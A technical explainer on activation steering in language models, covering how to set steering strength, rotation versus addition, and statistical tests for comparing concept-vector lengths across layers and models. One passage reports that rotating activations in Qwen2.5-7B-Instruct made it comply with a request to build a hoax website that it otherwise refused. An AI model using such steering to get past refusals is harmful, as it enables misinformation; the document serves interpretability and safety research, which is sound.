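The three-probe test would largely miss an onion representation, because position depends on the scale of each part of h, not on the total length of h. Dividing h by its length leaves the ratios between the parts unchanged. In the toy model, the unit-length version of (1.16, 0.4) still has b at 0.4 times the scale of the first a. The division does remove some information, since the sequences "a" and "a, a" have the state vectors (1, 0) and (1.4, 0), which become identical at unit length.

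For the same reason, layer normalisation wouldn't prevent a transformer from using onion representations. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion representations could occur in transformers, where a residual stream of limited size has to represent a very large number of features, but they tested only GRUs on this one artificial task. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists no other example of a concentric representation.

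## Choosing how much of a steering vector to add

Additive steering changes an activation h to

h_new = h + αs

while the model processes text, usually at one layer and for every token. The coefficient α sets the dose. If it is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense. Models seem to represent concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment mainly in an activation's direction, but α sets a length, so the same α can affect two tokens very differently.

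### Keeping the vector's length or removing it

Anyone steering with a difference of means s must first decide whether to keep its length. If s keeps its length, adding it with α = 1 moves the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it. Braun steered this way, as did Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) in the main experiments of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Scaling s to length 1 instead makes α the length of the added vector, so α has to be chosen anew. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) and *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) both start from unit vectors.

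Keeping the steering vector s at its original length gives the coefficient α a natural unit. This unit adapts to the layer, because s scales with the activations. But s may be short only because the examples point in different directions, and adding it then gives a weak push toward a behaviour that may need a strong one.

Scaling steering vectors to unit length means that a given coefficient α adds a vector of the same length for every behaviour, which allows a fair comparison of directions. It is also safer for probe weights and dictionary vectors, whose own lengths are often arbitrary. The drawback is that unit length gives no guide to choosing α. Vu and Nguyen found that activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct get longer from layer to layer, so a value of α tuned at one layer can be far too small at a later one.

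Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, scale the direction of a logistic probe to a length equal to the distance between the two class means along that direction. Marks and Tegmark's rule gives the same length. Adding the vector with α = 1 then moves an activation by that distance.

Training can also determine the vector's length. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) start with a vector of zeros and train it by reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. They then add the trained vector without scaling it by a separate coefficient.

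### What α does to the angle

Let r be the length of an activation and c its cosine with the concept's direction v̂. The part of the activation along v̂ has length rc, and the rest has length r√(1 − c²). Adding αv̂ changes the first part to rc + α and leaves the rest alone. For the new activation to have a cosine of γ with v̂, the two parts must be in the ratio γ to √(1 − γ²). Solving for α gives

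α = r[γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c]

Aparin and Gaintseva use this formula to calculate a separate coefficient for every token. Adding the steering vector doesn't change the part of the activation perpendicular to it, so the new length is r√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). The table shows the results of both formulas for activations of length 20.

| Target cosine (γ) | α if c = −0.2 | α if c = 0 | α if c = 0.2 | New length if c = 0 |
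|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 20.1 |
| 0.3 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 21.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 23.1 |
| 0.7 | 23.2 | 19.6 | 15.2 | 28.0 |
| 0.9 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 36.5 | 45.9 |

Suppose an activation has length 20 and is perpendicular to the concept. Raising its cosine with the concept to 0.3 requires adding a unit steering vector with a coefficient of 6.3, which lengthens the activation by 5 per cent. Raising the cosine to 0.7 requires a coefficient of 19.6 and lengthens the activation by 40 per cent. If the activation has length 200 instead, a coefficient of 6.3 produces a cosine of only 0.03.

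Adding a steering vector can also shorten an activation. If h has length 20 and a projection of −6 on the concept's direction, adding 6 units in that direction removes the projection and shortens h by 5 per cent. If the projection is +6, adding 6 units lengthens h by 13 per cent. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) objects to additive steering because it changes the activation's length. The paper argues that normalisation layers keep lengths stable, so steering shouldn't disturb them.

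### Rotating instead of adding

You et al. rotate each activation towards the concept's direction without changing its length. A number t between 0 and 1 sets the fraction of the angle to close. For instance, if t = 0.25, an activation 80 degrees from the concept's direction ends up 60 degrees away.

A gate sets t separately for each token. It sets t to zero when the activation already leans towards the truthful direction, and increases t as the activation leans the other way. With one published choice of settings, the gate closes at a cosine of about 0.01 and is almost fully open at −0.1.

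Vu and Nguyen use a fixed plane that contains the concept's direction and one other direction. They rotate the part of the activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle and leave the rest unchanged. This angle is measured within the plane, so it is not the angle between the whole activation and the concept. For example, if an activation has length 20 and its part in the plane has length 6, rotating that part all the way to the concept's direction gives a cosine of only 0.3 between the whole activation and the concept.

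The results for rotation look strong. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, You and colleagues used rotation to raise the average score of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.2 to 53.2 per cent, while ordinary addition raised it to 40.5. For the model's written answers, a score combining truthfulness and informativeness rose from 48.2 to 54.6 with rotation and to 49.7 with addition. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rotation raised the score for written answers from 74.4 to 77.8, while addition lowered it to 68.0.

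However, ordinary addition had no gate, so some of the advantage may come from leaving the right tokens unchanged. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) had a related problem when it compared several directions using gated rotation. It matched the doses on neutral sentences, but the gate opened by different amounts on the task text, so some directions got larger doses there. It did not include a run without the gate.

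*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) offers a closer comparison between its rotation and a matched additive update, both used to steer models away from several kinds of harmful output. The rotation blocked more harmful output, and both methods mostly preserved the activations of benign prompts.

### Controlling angle and length separately

Rotation and addition differ in whether they fix the final cosine and whether they keep the activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods that combine these choices differently. The table shows what each method does to two activations, one of length 20 with a cosine of 0 and one of length 40 with a cosine of −0.2. All six are set to bring the first activation to a cosine of 0.3.

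| Method | First activation: cosine, length | Second activation: cosine, length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | 0.30, 21.0 | −0.04, 39.2 |
| Fixed addition, then rescaling to the old length | 0.30, 20 | −0.04, 40 |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | 0.30, 20 | 0.10, 40 |
| Addition matched to a target cosine | 0.30, 21.0 | 0.30, 41.1 |
| Rotation to a target cosine | 0.30, 20 | 0.30, 40 |
| Rotation to a target cosine, with length times 1.2 | 0.30, 24 | 0.30, 48 |

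They steered seven models at a layer three-quarters of the way through the network, on the four datasets from their probing experiments. They measured the damage to ordinary text by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, on Wikipedia passages.

Matched addition and rotation to the same cosine performed similarly at low target cosines. At high target cosines, matched addition had much lower perplexity and kept more of the model's general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU benchmark. Both methods give an activation the same direction, so only the activation's length can explain the difference.

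Keeping the length of the activations constant did not always hurt. Rescaling them to their original length after adding a fixed amount of the steering vector made little difference. At high doses, rotating them by a fixed angle did far more damage than rescaled addition, although both methods preserve length. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this difference to how the dose varies between tokens.

Attention sinks might explain part of the pattern. A sink token might, for example, have one coordinate of 1,000 and a total length of about 1,000. Adding a fixed 19.6 units turns it by about 1 degree. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the large coordinate to about 710, while matched addition leaves that coordinate at 1,000. The two methods that shrink it did the most damage. Repeating the comparison without steering the first token would test this explanation.

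### The length-factor experiment

Aparin and Gaintseva isolated the effect of length by rotating activations to a target cosine and then multiplying their length by a factor β between 0.9 and 1.2. The table compares β = 1.0, which is plain rotation, with β = 1.2. It gives perplexity relative to the unsteered model and task gain in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, β = 1.0 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1.0 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
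|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longer activations had 1.8 times lower perplexity, and β = 1.2 was the best of the four factors in every run. At any target cosine, task scores differed by at most 2.5 points across the four factors. So length affects how well the model keeps writing much more than it affects how strongly the concept appears.

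A cosine of 0.7 is too high for practical use, because perplexity is at least 83 times its normal value and the task gain has passed its peak. A cosine of 0.3 gives most of the gain while raising perplexity only 1.7-fold, and the length of the activations hardly matters there. Lowering the target cosine is therefore a far better way to avoid damaging the text than lengthening the activations.

Aparin and Gaintseva conjecture that an activation's length determines how much information it can carry. If a strong concept takes up most of a fixed length, less remains for the context. The geometry partly supports this. Suppose an activation starts perpendicular to the concept vector and is rotated to a cosine of 0.7 with it. At constant length, the rest of the activation shrinks to 71 per cent of its original size. With β = 1.2 it keeps 86 per cent, and with matched addition it keeps all of it.

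But normalisation removes β before the next module reads the activation, so the extra length must act through the skip connection. If the rest of the activation shrinks, later updates are larger in comparison and may outweigh the context. This would produce the same results without any general limit on capacity, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

The study used one layer per model, one random seed and only difference-of-means vectors. Its averages also hide large differences between models. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, perplexity at a cosine of 0.7 was 453 times normal with β = 1.0 and 282 times normal with β = 1.2. Aparin and Gaintseva don't give a rule for choosing β in a new model.

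In a further test, turning the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees while keeping the cosine and the length fixed raised perplexity by a factor of about 1.2. A steering method that sets the cosine correctly can therefore still raise perplexity if it disturbs directions unrelated to the concept.

### Setting the dose from the activation

The simplest way to allow for differences in length is to make the added vector's length a fraction of each activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds α‖h‖v̂ to each activation h and tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At every layer and in every model, this turns an activation perpendicular to the concept by 17 degrees when α = 0.3 and by 45 degrees when α = 1. For other activations, the turn also depends on the starting angle. Sink tokens receive very large additions because their activations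 are so long. With α = 0.3, an activation of length 1,000 gets a vector of length 300, so it may be wise to leave such tokens out.

Stolfo and colleagues instead set a target projection. For an instruction such as "answer in JSON", they calculate the average projection on the concept's direction across prompts that contain the instruction. They then choose a coefficient for each token that moves its projection to this average. If the average is 8, a token with a projection of 5 gets +3 and one with a projection of 10 gets −2. In four models, this raised the share of answers in the right format from about 10 to about 30 per cent when the prompt didn't mention the format.

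A target projection suits some instructions better than others. For answer length, which is a matter of degree, Stolfo and colleagues tried several coefficients instead. For including or avoiding a particular word, they started from the calculated coefficient and searched nearby values. Even with a fixed target, the angle between the activation and the steering vector depends on the activation's length. A projection of 8 gives a cosine of 0.4 if the activation has length 20, and 0.2 if it has length 40.

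Herbster and colleagues use projections to decide which tokens to steer. They leave a token alone if its projection is above m, the value at their probe's decision boundary. They move each token below m either to a target in the positive class or to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary. Suppose the class means are at 2 and 8 and the boundary is at 5. A token at 6 stays where it is. A token at 3 moves to 8 if the target is the positive class mean, or to 7 if it is mirrored.

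| Projection before steering | Fixed addition, α = 1 | Moved to the positive mean | Mirrored across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 10.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 |

Fixed addition overshoots for the two tokens that needed little or no correction. Herbster and colleagues tested all three methods on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, with system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. All three largely restored honest and compassionate answers, as scored by another language model. But fixed addition reduced general capability the most and led to much more repetition in multi-turn conversations. Mirroring preserved capability best, and moving tokens to a target was nearly as good, reducing capability only when steering Llama towards honesty.

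Other rules use different evidence that a token needs steering. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a rule that compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, and steers weakly where they hardly differ. Another rule steers more strongly when a probe gives the activation a low score. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when activations already align with the desired behaviour, and when prompts are unlike the examples used to build the vector.

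The amount of steering can also change as the model generates its answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* steers only the first few positions, and compares this with reducing the amount linearly or exponentially as the answer gets longer. When the amount is set by a target cosine, stopping means skipping the operation, because a target of zero would still remove any part of the concept already in the activation.

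Because so many rules are in use, "α = 0.5" may mean unrelated things in different papers. In one method that *Steering Geometry* (2026) tested, α is how long an activation follows a differential equation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) converted angles into target cosines for its comparison, but still had to try additive coefficients on a separate scale from −10 to 10. Reporting the cosine before and after steering, and the change in length, would make steering strengths comparable across most methods.

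### Why more steering can do less

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied α in a simplified model of next-word prediction without layer normalisation, in which every word belongs to one concept. For each word z, let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept minus its average after contexts without it. Steering with the difference of means at its own length then changes the probability p(z) to

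p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)e^(αM(z′))

as Garreau's talk *Towards understanding steering strength* (2026) sets out in an equivalent form. Each unit of α multiplies a word's weight by e^M(z) before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that the model can choose between "the", with M = 0, "happy", with M = 1, and "ecstatic", with M = 2.

| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words |
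|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 9.6% | 58.5% | 31.9% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 100.0% |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as "ecstatic" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall happens to every word except those with the highest or lowest M. The concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, so someone who measures only that total won't notice that the probability is concentrating on a single word.

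They also calculate how much steering raises the loss on ordinary text. Near α = 0, the average loss grows by ½α² times the average variance of M, so doubling α quadruples the increase. The concept's probability changes in proportion to α at first, so a small α raises the loss only slightly relative to how much it changes that probability.

The loss in a real transformer stops growing when α is very large. Once αs is much longer than h, h + αs points almost exactly along s, and normalisation removes its length, so the model predicts the same next words whatever the prompt was. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models towards joy with α = 200, likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

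Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched the theory. The probabilities of individual words rose and fell, and the loss was U-shaped around zero and levelled off when large amounts of the steering vector were added. The curve for the concept sometimes lost its S shape because punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the text degenerated. The theory doesn't account for such failures and assumes each context contains only one concept.

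Effects on behaviour can also reverse. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, the average task gain for plain rotation rose from 6.0 points at a cosine of 0.3 to 6.7 at 0.5, then fell to 3.5 at 0.7. Vu and Nguyen's method must produce some reversal because a full turn returns to the start. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to create a hoax website at 20 degrees, complied at 200 degrees, and at 300 degrees refused again and offered to explain how to recognise misinformation.

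For some inputs, adding even a small amount of the vector has the wrong effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector made the behaviour less likely. Gao and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on where an activation lies in the directions perpendicular to the steering vector, because some regions there help to activate the concept and others suppress it. They argue that we can't tell these regions apart from the differences used to make the vector. If so, no rule based only on s and the activation's length can give the right amount for every input.

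### Searching for a dose

These results narrow the search for α, but some search is still needed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest α at which the model still works. Above that value, a few words take up most of the probability, or the output stops depending on the prompt. Within the working range, they recommend choosing the α that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the rise in loss below a set limit.

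Herbster and colleagues chose their doses in a similar way. They tried different layers and coefficients, discarded any setting whose answers scored below 90 per cent of normal coherence, and chose the remaining setting with the strongest effect. For a new vector, reasonable starting doses are those that bring a typical activation's cosine with the vector to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The formula for α converts these cosines into coefficients, using the median length of activations at that layer and their typical cosine with the vector before steering. Individual prompts are worth checking as well as the average, because steering can have the opposite effect on some prompts even when it works on average.

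## Comparing two concept vectors step by step

Someone choosing a steering dose can scale the vector to length 1 and ignore its original length. But anyone who claims that a model represents one concept more strongly than another because its vector is longer needs the original lengths and several other measurements. For two difference-of-means vectors, the procedure has six steps:

1. Make both vectors with the same method, at the same layer and token position, from the same number of examples.
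2. Recompute each length with randomly flipped signs or shuffled labels, to find the length that noise alone produces.
3. Resample the examples to get an interval for the difference between the two lengths.
4. Divide both lengths by the typical activation length at that layer and position.
5. Calculate the directional agreement and, on held-out examples, the discriminability index d′.
6. Steer with both vectors, turning activations by the same angle, and compare the effects.

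The procedure doesn't cover probe weights or dictionary vectors, whose lengths can depend on a penalty or a convention. For probes, one can compare the calibrated product w·δ instead.

### Equal conditions

Published vectors have often been rescaled, so their original length is lost. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes rescaling every vector to the length of the average activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made vectors for seven behaviours and rescaled the vectors within each layer to their average length. Rescaling makes steering doses easier to compare, but it leaves every vector from a layer equally long, so comparing the original lengths requires going back to the activations.

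Sample sizes also differ between concepts. Raj had 900 pairs for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and 204 for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. If the differences in each pair had length 10, noise alone would give a vector of length 0.33 for sycophancy and 0.70 for corrigibility. Recomputing the sycophancy vector from 204 randomly drawn pairs, several times over, removes this difference in noise.

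### The length that noise produces

Swapping the two examples in a pair turns the difference Δᵢ into −Δᵢ. If the concept had no consistent effect on activations, both signs would be equally likely, and flipping them at random would produce averages about as long as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of flipped averages at least as long as s) / (1 + number of flipped averages)

If none of 999 random flips gives a length as large as the real one, p is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones. Without it, p could be zero, which no finite number of flips can justify. The test is exact if the differences have a symmetric distribution when there is no effect, as *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) notes for the same test applied to benchmark scores.

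For unpaired examples, one shuffles the labels across both sets instead. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) did this with concept vectors for image classifiers. The vectors from shuffled labels did not follow a normal distribution, and a t-test underestimated how much they varied. Counting shuffles avoids this problem.

If someone has searched many layers for the longest vector, the null distribution should use the longest vector across all layers from each shuffle. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied this idea to a search over dictionary entries. The largest difference between two sets of texts was 31.55, while the largest differences from 200 shuffles averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. When the paper divided each difference by the entry's spread, however, random labels gave larger values than the real labels, because much of that spread was noise.

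A significant result only shows that the two sets of examples differ consistently. An imbalance in answer letters between the sets would produce a significant result as easily as the concept itself. If two vectors both pass the test, we still don't know which is longer.

### An interval for the difference

One can estimate how precisely the data determine a vector's length by drawing 250 pairs with replacement from the original 250, recomputing the vector and its length, and repeating this at least a thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of these lengths form a 95 per cent confidence interval. To compare two concepts, it is better to calculate the difference between their lengths in each round and take the middle 95 per cent of those differences. If both vectors come from the same questions, each round should use the same draw of questions for both.

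In high dimensions, this method overestimates length because resampling adds to the noise already in s, and noise makes vectors longer. Suppose that 250 differences of length 10 share no common direction. Their average has length 0.63, but the averages of resampled pairs have lengths close to 0.89. The interval then excludes both the observed length and the true length, which is zero.

Splitting the pairs into two random halves avoids the bias. If s₁ and s₂ are the vectors from the two halves, their inner product s₁·s₂ estimates the squared length of the true difference, because the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. Resampling each half separately gives an interval with the right centre. If the inner product is negative, the length is indistinguishable from zero in this data. For vectors far above the noise floor, the correction is so small that the simple interval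 is good enough.

### An invented example

Suppose that two concepts have 250 pairs each, from the same layer and token position, where the typical activation has length 20.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the differences | 10 | 6 |
| Directional agreement | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Length of the concept vector | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Typical length after random sign flips | 0.63 | 0.38 |
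| Vector length divided by activation length | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Spread of the classes along the vector | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Discriminability index d′ | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Both vectors are far longer than noise alone would make them, and B's measured length is 8 per cent, or 0.4, greater than A's. If the two activations in a pair vary independently along the vector, and the two concepts have separate sets of pairs, the 95 per cent interval for this difference is about −0.1 to 0.9. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show that B's true length is greater.

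The two concepts differ clearly in the other rows. In a typical pair, concept A changes the activation more than B does, but half of that change cancels out in the average because the differences point in different directions. B causes smaller, more consistent changes, and its classes overlap much less. If the classes follow normal distributions, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 84 per cent of activations correctly for A and 99 per cent for B. This gap isn't noise, since the interval for the difference in d′ runs from about 2.1 to 2.9.

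One could call A stronger because each example changes more, or B stronger because the classes are easier to separate. Reporting both numbers is clearer than choosing one as the strength of the concept.

One should calculate d′ on examples that were not used to make the vector, because reusing examples can inflate it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one concept. The best neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the examples used to select them and about 2 on new examples. For several concepts, d′ fell below the value for made-up concepts.

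### Steering by the same angle

If we added A and B to activations at their own lengths, B would get a slightly larger push. To compare directions fairly, each vector should turn the activation by the same angle ψ. If the activation starts at an angle θ from the concept's direction, the length to add follows from the law of sines:

added length = ‖h‖ sin ψ / sin(θ − ψ)

Setting the same target cosine for A and B turns activations by different angles when the starting cosines differ. If activations have a typical cosine of 0.1 with A and −0.1 with B, raising both to 0.3 turns the activation 12 degrees toward A or 23 degrees toward B. Turning it 10 degrees toward either vector instead gives a final cosine of 0.27 with A or 0.07 with B. For activations of length 20, that 10-degree turn requires adding 3.6 units of A's direction or 3.5 units of B's.

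The comparison also needs controls, because any sufficiently large change affects the output. Wu and colleagues steered models towards a concept such as Paris and measured how much the log-probability of Paris words rose relative to Tokyo words. They counted a concept as steerable only if its own vector raised this relative log-probability, the other concept's vector lowered it, and random vectors did neither. Raj compared concept vectors with random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, and vectors that changed the output on unrelated text by the same amount. The concept vectors had much larger effects than all three controls.

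The third control is to compare the vectors' side effects. Matching by angle is not enough, because two vectors that turn an activation by the same angle can disturb the rest of the model's output by different amounts.

Even with good controls, effects on two different concepts may not share a scale. A rise of 10 percentage points in refusals is not obviously a larger or smaller effect than a rise of 10 points in positive reviews. The behavioural check works better for comparing the same concept across layers or models.

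Geometry can't replace this check. Raj measured the cosines between the seven behaviour vectors and then tested how steering one behaviour affected the others. The cosines predicted these side effects significantly but only modestly.

### Comparing layers

Activations usually get longer with depth, so a concept vector can get longer just because they do. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured this growth across a range of layers in three models. Activations became 4.3 times as long in GPT-2 small, 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base, and only 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B. The increase from the input vectors to the last layer can be much larger, often several orders of magnitude according to *LayerRoPE* (2026). Vu and Nguyen found exponential growth in every model they tested, but the rate differed even within one model family, so correcting for this growth requires measurements from the model being studied.

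The table shows another invented example, in which the same pairs yield a vector at two layers.

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the concept vector | 5 | 12 |
| Typical activation length | 20 | 80 |
| Vector length as a share of activation length | 25% | 15% |
| Turn when added to a perpendicular activation | 14.0° | 8.5° |
| Spread of the classes along the vector | 2.5 | 4.0 |
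| Discriminability index d′ | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The vector more than doubles in length, but it falls from 25 to 15 per cent of the activation's length. It would have had to grow to 20 to stay at 25 per cent. Adding it at the later layer therefore changes an activation's direction less, although a probe can separate the classes better there.

The raw lengths still give a lower bound on what the modules between the two layers added. In an ordinary transformer, the skip connection carries the original difference of 5 forward unchanged, so for the difference to reach 12, those modules must have added a difference at least 7 long. Without their contribution, the vector would have shrunk to 6 per cent of the activation's length. This argument fails in newer designs that change how layer outputs are combined. *LayerRoPE* describes one of these, Attention Residuals, which replaces the plain sum with a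 learned weighted sum and keeps activation lengths bounded.

Different measures can also peak at different layers. Vu and Nguyen found that the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was strongest at an intermediate depth and then weakened slightly, although the direction still separated the prompts in later layers. Wu and colleagues found that steering worked best about 80 per cent of the way through every Qwen3 model they compared. A late intervention has fewer layers after it to amplify or undo it, so the best layer for steering need not be the one with the clearest representation.

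Choosing the best of many layers and measuring the effect on the same data exaggerates the result. Raj chose each layer using one set of questions, then measured the effect at the same layer on a second set. The effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, so in this case the choices generalized well to the second set.

### How activation length varies

The "typical activation length" in these ratios depends on the tokens measured. Aparin and Gaintseva measured activation lengths three quarters of the way through seven models, on ten kinds of text. For four of these models, the table gives the standard deviation of the lengths as a percentage of their mean.

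| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

In Llama and Qwen, most of the variation across prompt tokens comes from the attention sinks at the start. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares the length of the first token's activation with that of other tokens in sixteen models. The highest ratio at any layer was 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, 203 in Mistral-7B, 10 to 42 in the Pythia models, 11 in Gemma-3-12b, 3 to 6 in the Qwen3.5 models and 1.5 to 2.7 in the OLMo-2 models. An untrained Gemma-3-4B had a ratio of 1, so the difference develops during training.

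The typical activation length should be a median, because a single sink can distort the mean. It should be measured at the token position the vector comes from, and on the same prompts.

Vector lengths in Gemma call for more caution because they vary widely even at the last prompt token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variation ranged from 5 to 13 per cent, depending on the kind of text. In Gemma-2-9B-it, it ranged from 17 per cent for biomedical questions to 88 per cent for scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's additional normalisation of module outputs is the cause, but they didn't test this by changing the architecture.

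Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found that activation lengths were concentrated around a common value in a set of models that included Gemma. The choice of text may explain the disagreement, because Guda used structured sets of prompts, and similar prompts should produce more similar lengths. Whatever the cause, a single ratio can be misleading for Gemma. If the middle half of the activations have lengths between 10 and 30, a vector of length 5 is 17 to 50 per cent as long as those activations. Reporting the quartiles along with the median shows that range.

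### Comparing models

Each model has its own arbitrary unit of length, so comparing vectors across models requires quantities that don't depend on the unit, though even these can be misleading.

| Quantity | Does it survive a change of model? | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector length, raw projection, steering coefficient | No | The unit of length differs |
| Length of a probe's weight vector | No | The unit and the penalty affect it |
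| Vector length divided by activation length | Yes | A few massive coordinates can shrink it |
| Ratio between two concepts' lengths in one model | Yes | Both models need the same examples |
| Directional agreement | Yes | It depends on the prompts |
| d′ on held-out examples | Yes | Unwanted differences between the sets can raise it |
| Cosine between vectors from different models | Only if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other | Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates |

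The layers have to correspond as well. Raj numbers the layers from zero and calculates each layer's depth by dividing its number by that of the last layer. Layer 20 of a 32-layer model is at depth 0.65, which corresponds roughly to layer 17 of a 28-layer model. This convention for choosing which layers to compare doesn't guarantee that they have similar functions.

Wu and colleagues show how raw units can contribute to a false finding. They made concept vectors in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The vectors were 12 to 27 per cent as long as the activations, with no clear trend by model size. When they used the same raw coefficient in every model, at a fixed relative depth, steering seemed to grow steadily stronger with model size.

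They then set the dose as a share of activation length and chose the layer and dose on held-out concepts. Steering still worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The effect grew by an estimated 0.31 per doubling of model size, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase remains possible. The models also came from separate training runs, so they may differ in more than size.

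The apparent law depended on the raw units, the measure and the choice of layer together, and correcting any one of them removed it. The original analysis measured the probability of a single target word. With the contrast between two concepts as the measure instead, even raw coefficients at a fixed layer produced no significant trend.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is easier because the two usually still share coordinates. Both should process exactly the same text, because chat formatting given only to the fine-tuned model can change its activations and the length of the vector.

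A change in length is easiest to interpret when the direction has stayed the same. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) uses two tests to compare directions for emotion in the word vectors of different languages. The first checks whether the cosine between two directions is higher than shuffled labels would produce. The second checks whether it is lower than one would expect from two random halves of the same data. A cosine of 0.8 can pass both tests, which would mean the directions are related but not identical.

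To compare a fine-tuned model with the original, one can adapt the second test. Each pair of examples gives one activation difference in the original model and one in the fine-tuned model. One divides each difference by its model's typical activation length, swaps the two differences in a random half of the pairs, and recomputes both concept vectors. Repeating the random swap many times shows how much the vectors' directions and lengths would differ by chance if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

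A few unrelated concepts should go through the same comparison. If fine-tuning made the vectors for sentiment, refusal and verb tense all 20 per cent longer relative to activation length, a 20 per cent increase for honesty would not be specific to honesty.

### Common claims and what they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Signs of a false reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Concept B has a longer vector than concept A." | Equal sample sizes and an interval for the difference that excludes zero | The difference disappears with equal samples or without the few largest coordinates |
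| "The model represents B more strongly than A." | Lengths, directional agreement and held-out d′ for both concepts | The measures disagree, or an unwanted difference such as the answer letter accounts for the gap |
| "The concept first appears in layer 12." | A vector longer than the longest one from each shuffle across all layers | Vectors from shuffled labels also get longer at layer 12 |
| "The concept is stronger in layer 20." | The same examples and token position in both layers, length relative to the median activation, and held-out d′ | Only the raw length rises, or unrelated concepts grow by the same factor |
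| "Fine-tuning strengthened the concept." | The same text in both models, similar directions, and a longer vector relative to activation length | All concept vectors became longer, or the new vector has a different direction |
| "Larger models represent the concept more strongly." | Relative lengths and held-out d′ at several model sizes, with layers chosen on separate data | The trend depends on raw units, one measure or one fixed layer |
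| "B steers better because its vector is longer." | Steering with both vectors at their own lengths and again at equal angles, with random and shuffled controls | B keeps its advantage at equal angles, so length can't be the whole explanation |
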